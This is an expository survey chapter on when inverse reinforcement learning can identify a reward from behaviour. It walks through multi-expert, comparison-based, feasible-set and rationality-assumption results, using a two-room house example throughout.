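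The value-distinguishing condition is awkward to check directly. *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) turns it into a calculation. The equations above form a matrix with one column for each unknown. The reward is determined up to a constant exactly when the rank of this matrix, the number of independent equations in it, is 2n − 1. For the two houses the rank is 3, as required. Rolland and colleagues also found the required rank of 35 in all 100 of their randomly generated problems with 18 states.

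They also showed that two discount factors in the same environment are enough only under a certain condition. Whenever we assign the states numbers that are not all equal, the choice of action in at least one state must change the average number at the next step. The two-room house meets this condition because someone in A can choose which room comes next. The same condition determines when one softmax expert in one environment is enough, provided we already know that the reward depends only on the state. In the original house, that assumption makes the two rewards for A equal, which gives v(B) = v(A) + 1 without a second environment.

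Writing the reward as f(s, a) is itself an assumption, and it matters once there are several environments. Suppose the 9 is a payment for getting from A to B, and not for choosing the action called "move". After the swap, the person would earn it by choosing "stay", and would behave exactly like someone with the true reward. Ng, Harada and Russell's 1999 result applies to every possible dynamics, so if the reward can depend on the next state, no number of altered houses with the same discount factor will rule out potential shaping. The theorem needs an assumption that the reward belongs to the action and not to its outcome, and for many human preferences the opposite seems more natural. (It is safe for rewards that depend only on the state, and varying the discount factor helps in either case.)

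Cao and colleagues point out that when the two environments are nearly alike, the equations still have a unique solution, but small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. Suppose that instead of swapping the actions, we make the doors stick once in a hundred tries. This passes the rank test. But the person now makes the right choice 71.1% of the time under the true reward and 71.3% under the shaped one (which still rewards each attempt), so telling the two rewards apart would take roughly 200,000 observed choices. Rolland and colleagues' version of the test for estimated dynamics requires a margin larger than the estimation error.

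### What no number of experts can reveal

Rolland and colleagues show that no number of experts can determine the reward if the state includes an exogenous variable, meaning one that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather or the stock market. This holds even if the variable behaves differently in each environment. For example, adding 5 to the reward whenever it rains increases every policy's value by the same amount, because no policy affects the rain. The experts' behaviour therefore can't reveal whether they like or dislike rain.

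Such gaps do no harm as long as no one can control the variable. Rolland and colleagues therefore try to recover less than the full reward. They prove that a reward learned from two experts is good enough for a third environment exactly when watching an expert there would not narrow the reward further. They tested this on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward was never identifiable, but after four experts in four wind patterns, more experts added no information, and the learned reward produced the best policy for new winds. But a machine that could control the wind would need to know what people think of wind, which the four experts' behaviour does not reveal.

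Demonstrations can determine the reward if its form is restricted enough. In a standard model of a firm's investment, with a productivity level that changes by itself, the matrix had rank 552, short of the 799 needed to determine the reward. Rolland and colleagues then assumed that the reward was a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and investment. Under that assumption, the behaviour of two experts determined all three weights exactly, with no unknown constant. As with Abbeel and Ng's driving features, the result depends on choosing the right features.

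### Deadlines as a source of variation

A single expert can supply the variation if the task ends at a known time, because people behave differently as a deadline approaches. On the last step in the two rooms, only the immediate reward counts. Someone in A with the true reward earns 0 for either action and is equally likely to choose either, whereas someone with the shaped reward earns 9 for moving and, at λ = 1, moves with odds of about 8,100 to 1.

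Kim, Shiragur and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Identification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out when this is enough for maximum-entropy experts in environments where each action's outcome is certain. The paths of such an expert follow Ziebart and colleagues' formula, so the relative frequency of two paths from the same start determines the difference between their total rewards. Kim and colleagues call a problem weakly identifiable if behaviour determines these differences, and strongly identifiable if it determines the reward for each state-action pair up to a constant.

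Recovering single rewards from totals requires a sufficiently varied set of paths. If every situation can be reached from every other and the deadline is far enough away, the requirement is that no whole number greater than 1 divides the length of every loop. Someone who strictly alternates between day and night shifts doesn't meet it, because adding a bonus to every day and subtracting the same amount from every night changes all schedules of the same length equally. A single state where it is possible to stay put is enough to meet the requirement. Kim and colleagues therefore advise a neuroscientist who wants to infer what a mouse values to build a maze in which the mouse can stand still.

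Even weak identifiability can fail when actions have random outcomes. In Kim and colleagues' counterexample, every action leads to a uniformly random next state, and one state is better than the rest. The expert can't influence which state comes next, so it acts at random, just as it would if all states were equally good. Cao and colleagues extended the positive result to random outcomes, provided that each state has as many independent actions as it has possible next states.

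### When the expert never makes a mistake

The results so far rely largely on the expert's mistakes, because their frequency shows how much better one action is than another. An optimal expert's choices show only which actions are best. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) showed that an experimenter who can set up any dynamics can still recover a state-only reward almost completely from an optimal expert's behaviour.

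They separate ambiguity that no experiment can remove from ambiguity that more experiments can remove. The first kind, representational ambiguity, covers rescaling the reward (which they liken to switching between dollars and cents), shifting it, and the constant reward that fits any behaviour. The second kind, experimental ambiguity, covers everything else that a given set of observations leaves open.

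Their procedure starts with what is in effect the two-room house. The experimenter pairs up the states and lets the agent either stay where it is or switch to the other state in the pair, which shows which one it prefers. One experiment tests all the pairs at once and halves the number of candidates for the best state. Repeating this finds the best state, and a similar process finds the worst. Next, in each remaining state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and a gamble that sends it to the best state with probability p and to the worst otherwise. If it takes the gamble when p is above 0.6 and refuses when p is below 0.6, that state is worth 0.6 on a scale from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). Each experiment halves the range of possible values for every remaining state at once. The number of experiments grows with log(d/ε), for d states and an accuracy of ε. For 1,000 states and an accuracy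 of 0.01, fewer than 30 are enough.

No one can rearrange a person's world so freely, and Amin and Singh themselves call the assumption unrealistic. They also ran a more modest experiment in which they could only build walls in a 10-by-10 maze, and compared many ways of inferring the reward from one maze. Even the best of these misjudged some square by more than 5 on average, when the most valuable square was worth 10. Observing behaviour in one setting can also be insufficient when the environment includes other people. *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* (Bergerault, Kone and Ramponi, 2026) studies games where one player commits to a strategy and the other responds, and shows that the responses to one fixed strategy can be insufficient to determine the reward even with unlimited data. This is an argument for actively choosing which strategies the other player faces.

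These results all assume that the experts share one reward and that the observer knows the dynamics, the discount factors and the behavioural model. If λ is unknown, the scale of the reward is unknown too, however many environments there are. If two drivers behave differently because they want different things, assuming they share a reward gives a wrong answer or no answer. Rolland and colleagues suggest watching one person as the environment changes, which is more plausible as long as what the person wants doesn't change and they have time to adapt.

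### Making the answer unique by convention

Economists usually have data from only one environment, and they have long supplied the missing number for each state by assumption. In each state they choose an anchor action, often doing nothing or leaving the market, and set its reward to a known value, usually zero. Rust did this in his 1987 model of when to replace bus engines. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) generalises the method to any rule that fixes a weighted average of the rewards in each state. Each such rule picks out exactly one reward, and finding it requires only an estimate of the policy and a standard value calculation.

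In the two-room house it is easy to see what such a rule can do:

| Room and action | True reward | "Staying pays 0" | "Rewards in each room sum to 0" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, stay | 0 | 0 | −0.45 |
| A, move | 0 | 9 | 0.45 |
| B, stay | 1 | 0 | 0.45 |
| B, move | 1 | −9 | −0.45 |

The first convention returns the misleading shaped reward. It would be right for a person who got nothing out of staying anywhere, but this person stays in B because they like it there. Nobody could detect this error from the behaviour, because all three columns fit it equally well.

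The choice of convention does no harm as long as the dynamics and the discount factor stay the same. The 2025 paper proves that even the difference in value between any two policies is then the same under every reward that fits. The paper does describe one kind of normalisation that adds new evidence. If hospital records include patients' outcomes under standard care, those outcomes can fix the average reward in each state.

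In *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning*, Belomestny, Naumov and colleagues (2025) use least squares to choose one reward from the family, giving more weight to the states and actions that the expert visits often. They prove how quickly an estimate approaches the chosen reward as data accumulate. They note that this selects a representative and does not remove the ambiguity. The chosen reward may therefore not be the expert's.

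### What comparisons add

Developers train language models partly on comparisons, in which a person sees two responses and says which is better. The usual model resembles the softmax expert. If two trajectories have total rewards G₁ and G₂, the person prefers the first with probability

1/(1 + exp(−(G₁ − G₂)/λ))

Unlimited comparisons therefore determine the difference between the totals, if λ is known.

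Unlike demonstrations, comparisons can pair outcomes that nobody was able to choose between, such as a sunny day and a rainy one. In Kim and colleagues' example, every action led to a random state, so demonstrations showed nothing, but a person can still say that they prefer a path through the better state. Comparisons also deal with next-state redistribution, which spreads a reward differently over the possible results of an action. If someone compares a successful attempt at a sticky door with a failed one, they reveal how they value each result, while their decision to try the door reveals only the average. If the rewards are random and people compare expected totals, comparisons determine only the average reward, though *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* points out that this is enough for most uses of a reward.

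Potential shaping is harder to detect. It changes the total reward of every complete trajectory from a given starting state by the same amount, so comparing such trajectories cannot reveal it. Comparing short clips can. For example, suppose someone compares a single step of staying in A with a single step of moving from A to B. Under the true reward they are indifferent, but under the shaped reward they almost always prefer the move. This works only if people judge a clip solely by what happens in it. If they also give credit for where it ends, which seems hard to avoid, they will prefer the move to the same degree under either reward, and the comparison will not distinguish the two.

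With language models, the comparison is normally between two complete responses to the same prompt. If we treat the prompt as the state and the whole response as one action, there is no next state, and Cao and colleagues' formula reduces to λ log π(a | s) + v(s), which leaves one number per prompt, v(s), unknown. Comparisons don't determine this number either, because adding a constant to the reward of every response to a prompt changes no preference between them. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) use the corresponding formula for a tuned model, where the logarithm of how much more likely tuning has made a response gives its reward, up to a term that depends only on the prompt. Using only samples of the models' responses, they reconstructed rewards whose correlation with those used in training was at least 0.89.

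For an ideal softmax expert, comparing responses to the same prompt reveals nothing about the reward that demonstrations would not. Comparisons help in practice because people can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. The unknown number added to the reward for each prompt does not matter when the model answers one question and stops. In a longer conversation, the model's answer influences what the user asks next, and comparisons within each prompt do not show which of those later prompts people would prefer to reach.

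## The view that the whole set of consistent rewards should be learned

Varied demonstrations and comparisons both require extra data, and often there is only one expert in one environment. Researchers have usually used a tie-break to pick a single reward, such as Ng and Russell's wide margin or one of the economists' conventions. Readers then can't tell which features of that reward come from the behaviour and which come from the tie-break. In 2021 Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues proposed computing every reward that fits the behaviour, called the feasible reward set, and leaving the choice among them to a later step.

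If the behavioural model is right, the set contains the true reward. Anything that holds for every reward in the set therefore follows from the behaviour and the model, without a tie-break rule for choosing among them. Where the rewards differ, the behaviour and the model don't determine which is correct. Researchers can postpone choosing a single reward until they know what it will be used for. Theorists can also study how much data the inference itself needs, which is hard to separate from the choice of tie-break when an algorithm returns only one reward.

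### What the set contains

Most of this work assumes an optimal expert. A reward belongs to the set if, under that reward, no action in any state beats the expert's own. Ng and Russell's inequalities test whether a given reward passes. The 2021 paper gave a formula that generates all the rewards that do. Choose any number V(s) for each state, and any number L(s, a) of zero or more for each action that the expert never takes. Then

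R(s, a) = V(s) − γ × (average of V(s′)) − L(s, a)

with L equal to zero for the expert's own actions. V(s) is the value of following the expert from state s, and L(s, a) is what the expert would lose by taking action a once.

In the two-room house, the true reward comes from setting V to 9 in room A and 10 in room B, with a loss of 0.9 for each wrong action. Raising the loss for leaving B to 101.9 produces the altered reward from the first section, in which leaving B earns −100.

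A softmax expert's behaviour leaves only the numbers V(s) unknown. If the expert is optimal and takes one action per state, the losses for the other k − 1 actions in each state are unknown too. With n states and k actions, there are n + n(k − 1) = nk free numbers, as many as in the reward itself. The optimal expert's behaviour limits how large some rewards can be relative to others, but it determines none of them exactly.

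### Measuring the error in an estimated set

In practice the observer must estimate the dynamics and the expert's policy, so the computed set is also an estimate. *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli, 2023) works out how much data is needed for a good estimate. In its setting, the task ends after H steps, the reward and the policy may change from step to step, and every reward lies between −1 and 1. The learner can choose any state, action and step, and then sees a random next state and an example of what the expert would do in the chosen state at that step. Real observers have less access than this, since they can't place a driver in any situation they choose.

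The distance between two rewards is the largest difference between them across all states, actions and steps. To compare two sets of rewards, Metelli and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any reward in one set and the closest reward in the other. The gaps are measured both from the true set to the estimated set and from the estimated set to the true set. Both directions are needed because an estimate that included all possible rewards would have no gap in the first direction, even though many of its rewards would be far from any that fits. An estimate containing only the zero reward would have no gap in the second direction, but it would miss other rewards that fit.

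An algorithm is "probably approximately correct" if, for any environment and expert, this distance is at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ. "Approximately" refers to the error ε, and "probably" refers to δ, which allows for an unlucky sample that misleads the learner. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, at least 95% of runs would return a set in which every feasible reward has a match that differs from it by at most 0.1 at every point, and every returned reward has such a match among the feasible ones.

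No algorithm could learn the whole set of consistent rewards if a tiny error in the dynamics could change the set completely. Metelli and colleagues prove that this can't happen as long as the set may contain any reward between −1 and 1. But it can happen under some of the restrictions that make rewards easier to identify. Suppose one action leads to room A or room B with equal probability, another leads to B 51% of the time and to A otherwise, and a person chooses the second. If the reward depends only on the room, they must like B at least as much as A. A learner who estimates the 51% as 49% concludes the reverse. Either the true set or the learner's set then contains a reward that is at least 1 away from every reward in the other, however small the error is. Without the restriction, a small bonus for the action itself can explain the choice under either probability, so the sets stay close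 together.

### How many samples the set requires

The main result is a lower bound. Any probably approximately correct algorithm needs, on some problems, a number of samples of order

(H³SA/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + S)

where H is the number of steps, S the number of states, A the number of actions, ε the accuracy and δ the allowed chance of failure. For H = 10, S = 100, A = 10, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the first factor is 100 million and the second is about 103, which makes roughly 10 billion samples.

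"Of order" omits a constant, which is small here. The exact lower bound applies to tasks of at least 12 steps with δ no larger than 1/32. With H = 12, δ = 0.03 and the other numbers unchanged, it is about 3.7 million samples on average. Metelli and colleagues also prove that sampling every state, action and step equally often matches the lower bound up to constants and logarithms. In this example, that guarantee requires more than a trillion samples, so the range of possible values for the true requirement is wide. If the dynamics are the same at every step, H³ becomes H² in both bounds. Halving ε always quadruples the number of samples, so the faster 1/n rates for imitation do not apply here.

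These samples all go towards learning the dynamics, because the bound holds even if the learner knows the expert's policy from the start.

The S inside the brackets appears because the learner has to cover the whole set. To plan for one known reward, a learner needs only the average value of the next state, one number for each state and action. The feasible set contains rewards with very different value functions, so a learner that has to cover them all must estimate the probability of every next state. The proof uses environments in which the expert's action leads to many next states with equal probability, while each other action makes half of them slightly more likely and the rest slightly less. The number of ways to choose the halves grows exponentially with S, and different choices give different feasible sets. Identifying the correct one takes information proportional to S. With 100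 states, log(1/δ) exceeds this term only if δ is below about 4 × 10⁻⁴⁴.

Earlier guarantees did not have the extra S. The 2021 paper gave one for uniform sampling, and in 2022 Lindner, Krause and Ramponi gave one for AceIRL, an algorithm that explores by running whole trajectories. Both guarantees are easier to achieve because they concern the error at a chosen pair of reference rewards instead of the worst reward in either set.

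### When the observer has only a fixed record

Most real applications are offline, meaning the observer has a record of past behaviour but can't experiment or ask the expert anything. Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli (2024) show in *Offline Inverse RL* that even unlimited data may not be enough to learn the feasible set in this setting, because whether the expert's action is the best one depends on where the other actions lead, and the record may contain no examples of them. Zhao, Wang and Bai (2023) had earlier studied how to learn the full set offline. According to Lazzati and colleagues, when the record leaves gaps, the rewards that method finds make the expert nearly optimal only if the recorded behaviour is close enough to the expert's.

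Lazzati and colleagues first relax the definition, so that a reward only has to make the expert's policy optimal from the starting state. What the expert would do in unreached states no longer matters. They then replace the feasible set with two others. The smaller contains the rewards that make the expert's policy optimal under every dynamics consistent with the data, and the larger contains those that do so under at least one. The feasible set lies between them, and they prove that no tighter pair can be learned from the same data.

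Suppose we have only seen an expert walk from A to B and stay there, so we don't know what "stay" does in A or what "move" does in B. The true reward, 1 for each step in B and 0 for each step in A, belongs to the smaller set, because even if "stay" in A also led to B, it would be no better than moving. If the walk is tiring, so that moving out of A has a reward of −0.5 instead of 0, the reward still fits the behaviour in the real house but belongs only to the larger set. If "stay" in A led to B without that penalty, walking there would be a mistake. A reward of 1 for "move" in B and 0 for everything else belongs to neither set, because "move" would earn more than "stay" wherever it led.

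The tiring walk illustrates a general problem. Lazzati and colleagues prove that if the record contains only a deterministic expert's behaviour, every reward in the smaller set gives the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any alternative. The observer can therefore never be certain that the expert accepted less immediate reward for the sake of a later one, and the method comes close to copying the expert. More varied data can fix this. Once the record includes someone choosing "stay" in A and remaining there, the reward with the tiring walk moves into the smaller set.

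With limited data, both sets are uncertain. Lazzati and colleagues' algorithm PIRLO shrinks its estimate of the smaller set and expands its estimate of the larger one, so that with high probability the feasible set still lies between them. These estimates can be used to check whether a reward from another method fits, doesn't fit, or the data are insufficient to tell. Lazzati and colleagues tried this with highway driving data and rewards a person could interpret.

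### One exception among a million states

The bounds on estimating the set grow with the number of states, and a driving system with a camera has too many possible states to count. In ordinary reinforcement learning, theorists often avoid this dependence by assuming a linear Markov decision process, in which rewards and dynamics are both linear in d known features. The amount of data needed then depends on d instead of the number of states. *How does Inverse RL Scale to Large State Spaces?* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2024) proved that this assumption doesn't remove the dependence on the number of states when estimating the feasible set, and *Reward Compatibility* (Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, 2025) gives a short proof.

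Suppose a task has one step, a million states and two actions. The reward is θ times a single feature, which is 1 for the first action and 0 for the second, and θ is between −1 and 1. The first action therefore has reward θ in every state, and the second has reward 0. If the expert takes the first action everywhere, any θ from 0 to 1 fits. If the expert takes the second action in just one state and the first in all the others, θ must be at least 0 and at most 0, so only θ = 0 fits. A learner that has checked 999,999 states and found no exception still doesn't know which of these sets is correct, so in the worst case it has to check every state.

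The difficulty disappears if the learner already knows the expert's policy everywhere, but that is rarely the case. Lazzati and colleagues instead change the question. They take one candidate reward r and measure how badly the expert does by its standards:

non-compatibility of r = (best possible value under r) − (expert's value under r)

Feasible rewards score 0, and other rewards can score close to 0. In the million-state task, with all states equally likely, a single exception raises the score of θ = 1 from 0 to only one millionth. The exception removes this reward from the feasible set, but a learner can estimate the reward's score well from a sample of states.

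Their algorithm, CATY-IRL, explores the environment thoroughly enough to plan for any reward it might later receive. Given a candidate reward, it estimates the two values and accepts the candidate if the difference is below a chosen threshold. In a linear environment, the data needed doesn't depend on the number of states. In a small environment without that structure, the extra S from the lower bound applies if the algorithm must be ready to judge all rewards, but not if it only has to judge a few. The 2025 paper extends the method to offline data and to experts who are suboptimal by a known amount.

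CATY-IRL only evaluates candidate rewards, so the candidates have to come from elsewhere. This is a smaller limitation than it seems, because the feasible set is infinite and no algorithm could list every reward in it.

### Making the set smaller

Imperfect demonstrators can rule out rewards that an optimal expert can't, if someone can say how imperfect they are. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026) give each demonstrator a declared limit on how much reward they lose compared with the best policy. Each limit defines a set of rewards, and if the limits are right, the true reward is in every set.

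The two-room example shows why this helps. On a scale where staying in B earns a reward of 1 per step, a person who shuttles in and out of B has a true regret of 4.3. Suppose we know their regret is at most 5. Under the altered reward, which gives −100 for leaving B, their regret would be more than 480, so we can discard that reward.

Adding demonstrators can never make the set larger, and Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues prove that none of them needs to be close to optimal. It is enough that every reward under which the ideal policy looks bad also pushes some demonstrator over their limit. They tested this on a grid with 20 shortcuts, where each demonstrator knew only one. The ideal policy's loss under the learned reward fell from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with 20, while with a maximum-entropy method it fell only from 0.564 to 0.550. They also trained a small language model on five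 demonstrators who could each use one of five arithmetic tools. It ranked the correct answer above a nearly correct one 75% of the time, whereas the maximum-entropy method averaged 32%.

A constant reward fits any behaviour, so it would have scored a perfect 0 in the grid test. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues avoid it by picking the reward that most favours the demonstrators over a deliberately poor baseline policy. Their results therefore depend on this tie-break and on the declared limits, as well as on the set. A limit that is too strict can exclude the true reward. If the limits are unknown, the researchers suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually while checking performance.

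Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, narrow the set of consistent rewards for language models. They pair responses from a model before and after it was trained to be less toxic, and look for a reward that ranks the trained model's response higher. The reward is a weighted sum of numbers that the original model uses to represent the text. A pair counts as a failure if the current reward ranks it wrongly or scores the two responses almost equally, and the method then requires the reward to separate them by a margin. They report that the resulting rewards vary less between runs. When they used these rewards to retrain a model, toxicity fell almost as much as with the true reward.

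They also prove that the extra demands make the feasible set strictly smaller, but this theorem is weaker than it looks. Doubling all the weights doubles every margin, so any reward that ranks the failures correctly will meet the demand once its weights are large enough. Unless the weights are limited, the margin rules out only exact ties and scaled-down copies of other rewards. With a limit, the margin may also exclude rewards that make the two responses almost equally good, and the true reward could be one of these.

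### Choosing from the set

A machine in a new environment still needs a single policy, but the rewards in the set may have different optimal policies. One option is to pick any reward from the set and use its optimal policy. A more cautious option is to choose the policy whose worst regret over the whole set is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, consider picking any reward too optimistic, and minimising the worst regret too conservative and hard to compute. They instead choose the policy with the smallest average regret over the set.

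Regret is the best possible value minus the value of the policy the machine chooses. The best possible value doesn't depend on that choice, and the policy's value is linear in the reward. Minimising average regret over the set therefore means choosing the policy with the highest value under the average reward, so that single reward can replace the whole set.

The average depends on how we weight infinitely many rewards. Lazzati and Metelli show that even weighting all rewards between −1 and 1 equally makes some expert policies more likely than others before anyone has seen any behaviour. They therefore change the region of rewards so that every deterministic policy gets an equal share. For an optimal expert, the average reward, after rescaling, is then 1 for the expert's action and 0 for any other in the states the expert visits. For a maximum-entropy expert who visits every state, it is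 log π(a | s). Both averages appeared in the first section as rewards defined from the behaviour alone, and both favour continuing that behaviour.

In the original environment this is harmless, since Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best policy for the average reward is also best for the true one. In the altered house, however, "move" in room A leaves the person in A and "stay" takes them to B. A machine that starts in A with the average reward earns 1 for every "move" and would lose one step of reward by going to B, so it stays in A forever, with a regret of 9, the largest possible. That would be the right choice for someone who valued the action itself, but this person wanted to be in B. In Lazzati and Metelli's own simulations, which reversed the effects of the arrow actions on a 10-by-10 grid, the policies also largely replayed the expert's actions.

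The set can contain rewards that lead to opposite choices. In an example adapted from Lazzati, Mutti and Metelli, an expert who can have a muffin, a cake or some soup always takes the muffin. One reward that fits this behaviour gives 1 to the muffin, 0.99 to the cake and −1 to the soup. Another swaps the values of the cake and the soup. If the muffins run out, a machine with the first reward serves cake and a machine with the second serves soup. Both rewards have a non-compatibility of 0, so that measure can't distinguish them. Averaging them doesn't help, because the cake and the soup then have the same value. The policy with the smallest worst-case regret is to toss a coin between the cake and the soup.

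More demonstrations of the same choice would not help, because the expert would keep taking the muffin. Lazzati and colleagues accept that compatibility has the same limits as the feasible set here, and that only further information about the expert, such as which of the other two options she prefers, could resolve the ambiguity.

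## The view that behaviour cannot reveal values without assumptions about rationality

The expert who always takes the muffin may not want it. She may be on a diet, intend to have the soup and give in every time she sees the tray. The methods described so far for finding her reward would miss this, because each assumes a behavioural model in which she is optimal, is a softmax expert, or loses no more than a declared amount of reward. More data would make the error worse. A softmax model treats mistakes as random, so if she gives in every day, it assigns an ever higher probability to her wanting the muffin.

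Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward if the observer assumes nothing about how rational the person is. They also argued that preferring simple explanations doesn't help.

### A planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person as a pair made up of a planner p and a reward R. The reward gives each action in each state a number between −1 and 1. The planner turns a reward into a policy, and contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A behavioural model, in the terms used so far, is a guess at the planner. A pair is compatible with an observed policy π if p(R) = π. They assume the observer knows the environment and what the person does in every state, so further observation would add nothing.

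Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward, some planner turns that reward into π. The proof uses a planner that outputs π whatever reward it receives. Behaviour doesn't narrow down the planner much either. Any planner that produces π for some reward is compatible with the behaviour, including the perfectly rational planner.

Observing behaviour in varied environments helps a lot when the behavioural model is known, but not when it is unknown. In the two-room house, someone who likes B and plans perfectly goes to B and stays there. So does someone who hates B and always chooses what is worst by their own standards. If we swap the effects of the two actions in room A, both people switch from "move" to "stay". Amin and Singh's experiments, which recover a state-only reward from an optimal expert, would give identical results for the two. Armstrong and Mindermann treat this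 as a further and worse kind of ambiguity, because observing more tasks need not resolve it.

They connect the result to the philosopher David Hume, who argued that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts about what is without some extra premise. Here the behaviour is the "is" and the reward is the "ought". The same point appears in the formula for the probability of seeing a policy if the reward is R:

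P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p)

The sum runs over all planners, and P(p) is the probability of each planner before any behaviour is observed. Without P(p), the left-hand side is undefined, so a Bayesian observer can't begin the inference. The parallel with Hume is imperfect because what a person wants may itself be a fact about them, and some replies to the theorem depend on this.

### No policy is safe against every reward

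Armstrong and Mindermann rule out hedging as an option for a machine that can't determine the reward. They use a theorem that Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues had proved for a related problem in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017). In that problem, a machine receives a reward signal that may be wrong. For example, standing in the shower short-circuits a household robot's sensor and produces the maximum reading. If any kind of error is possible, the robot can't tell whether the false reading is the one from the shower or the one it gets for baking cakes. Armstrong and Mindermann replace the faulty signal with the person's behaviour.

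The proof compares a reward R with its negative. From a given starting state, let M be the highest value that any policy can achieve under R, and m the lowest. A policy with value v under R has value −v under −R, where the best possible value is −m. So

regret under R = M − v

regret under −R = −m − (−v) = v − m

A policy's regret under R and its regret under −R add up to M − m, where M and m are the highest and lowest values any policy can have under R. At least one of the two regrets is therefore (M − m)/2 or more. M − m is also the regret of the worst policy under R. So if we choose the R that makes M − m largest, every policy has, under either R or −R, at least half the largest regret that any policy could have under any reward. Behaviour excludes neither R nor −R, so the machine can't rule out a regret this large.

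In the two-room house, starting from A, M is 9 and m is 0. Going to B and staying has a regret of 0 if the person likes B and 9 if they hate it. Moving at every step has a regret of 4.3 in the first case and 4.7 in the second. No policy keeps the regret below 4.5 in both cases.

This is a worst-case statement. A machine that assigned R a thousand times the probability of −R could go to B with little expected loss, but the behaviour gives it no grounds for that ratio. Armstrong and Mindermann's introduction describes the potential regret as "near-maximal", but the theorem gives only half the maximum. Everitt and colleagues don't find their version surprising, because allowing every possible error removes any connection between the signal and the true reward. They get positive results by assuming that some states give correct readings and that only a limited number of the others give incorrect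 ones.

### Wrong explanations that are as short as the right one

Results of this kind, which researchers call "no free lunch" theorems, usually lose their force once we prefer simple hypotheses. A curve through a set of points could do anything between them, but betting on a smooth one works well. Armstrong and Mindermann's main claim is that the same preference fails for planners and rewards. They construct three "degenerate" pairs from the policy alone, and a fourth by flipping the signs in the true pair. For the person in the two-room house who likes B, they are as follows:

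| Pair | Planner | Reward in A (stay, move) | Reward in B (stay, move) | What a machine starting in A does to maximise the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | Optimal | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | Goes to B and stays |
| Indifferent | Does the same whatever the reward is | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | Anything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | Copies the person |
| Anti-greedy | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | 0, −1 | −1, 0 | Never leaves A |
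| Sign-flipped | Takes the worst action in the long run | 0, 0 | −1, −1 | Never leaves A |

All five pairs produce the same behaviour. Under the indifferent pair, the person wants nothing and acts by reflex. Under the greedy pair, they want to do exactly what they do. This pair uses the reward from the first section, which gives 1 for the expert's own actions. Under the anti-greedy pair, they want to do anything other than what they do, and fail every time. A machine that adopted either of the last two rewards would have the maximum regret of 9.

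To measure simplicity, Armstrong and Mindermann use Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. The argument has three steps:

1. Given any compatible pair, a short program computes the policy by applying the planner to the reward. The policy is therefore at most slightly more complex than the simplest compatible pair.
2. Given the policy, a short program builds each degenerate pair. The greedy reward, for instance, only has to check whether an action is the one that the policy picks.
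3. Each degenerate pair is therefore at most c bits longer than the simplest compatible pair, where c covers the short programs in the first two steps.

The constant c doesn't grow with the complexity of the person. A full description of someone's behaviour might take billions of bits, while these programs are a few lines of code.

The argument is even shorter for the sign-flipped pair, which differs from the true pair by only two minus signs. Flipping the signs again restores the true pair, so neither pair can be more than c bits longer than the other. It isn't obvious which should be shorter, because "maximise the reward" and "minimise the cost" take about the same amount of code, and engineers who design controllers routinely write the second.

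Two pairs within c bits of each other can still have very different weights under a standard simplicity prior, which halves the weight of a hypothesis for each extra bit. A gap of ten bits would favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. The proof shows that simplicity can't be relied on to exclude the wrong pairs, but to show that it would favour a degenerate pair, Armstrong and Mindermann need the true pair to be considerably longer than the degenerate one.

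They also consider other measures of simplicity. Counting running time seems to penalise the greedy pair, because its planner has to evaluate the policy once for each action. But the indifferent pair runs as fast as the policy itself, and a greedy planner with access to the reward's source code could detect its form and evaluate the policy only once. Limiting the complexity of the planner alone, or of the reward alone, doesn't help, because one of the two is trivial in each degenerate pair. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow a mixture that is indifferent in some states and greedy in the others.

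### Where the proof gives way to argument

The length of a program depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the true pair is the single symbol 0 and every other pair takes pages to write. Switching languages changes all lengths by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore limit their results to "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which c is small, and acknowledge that how to define "reasonable" is a long-standing open question. The restriction is mild, since any ordinary language can express a minus sign or a loop over actions briefly.

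The claim that the true pair has a much longer description than the degenerate ones has weaker support, and they call it a conjecture. By a "reasonable" pair they mean one that fits human judgements about rationality. They can't define this formally, because a formal definition would probably solve the whole problem, so their argument is mostly qualitative.

A reasonable pair must contain a lot of information about bias. In an experiment by Ariely and colleagues, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A reasonable pair implies how strong this effect is in every situation, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information, because under two of them the person never makes a mistake, and under the anti-greedy pair they make one at every step.

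Some of the information also seems to come from the person judging the behaviour. Miller found in 1984 that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, which involves two choices between gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument for one of the answers. If a pair of values and a model of rationality depends on judgments like these, it can't be derived from the behaviour alone. People have also tried for thousands of years to separate human goals from human errors without finding a simple method.

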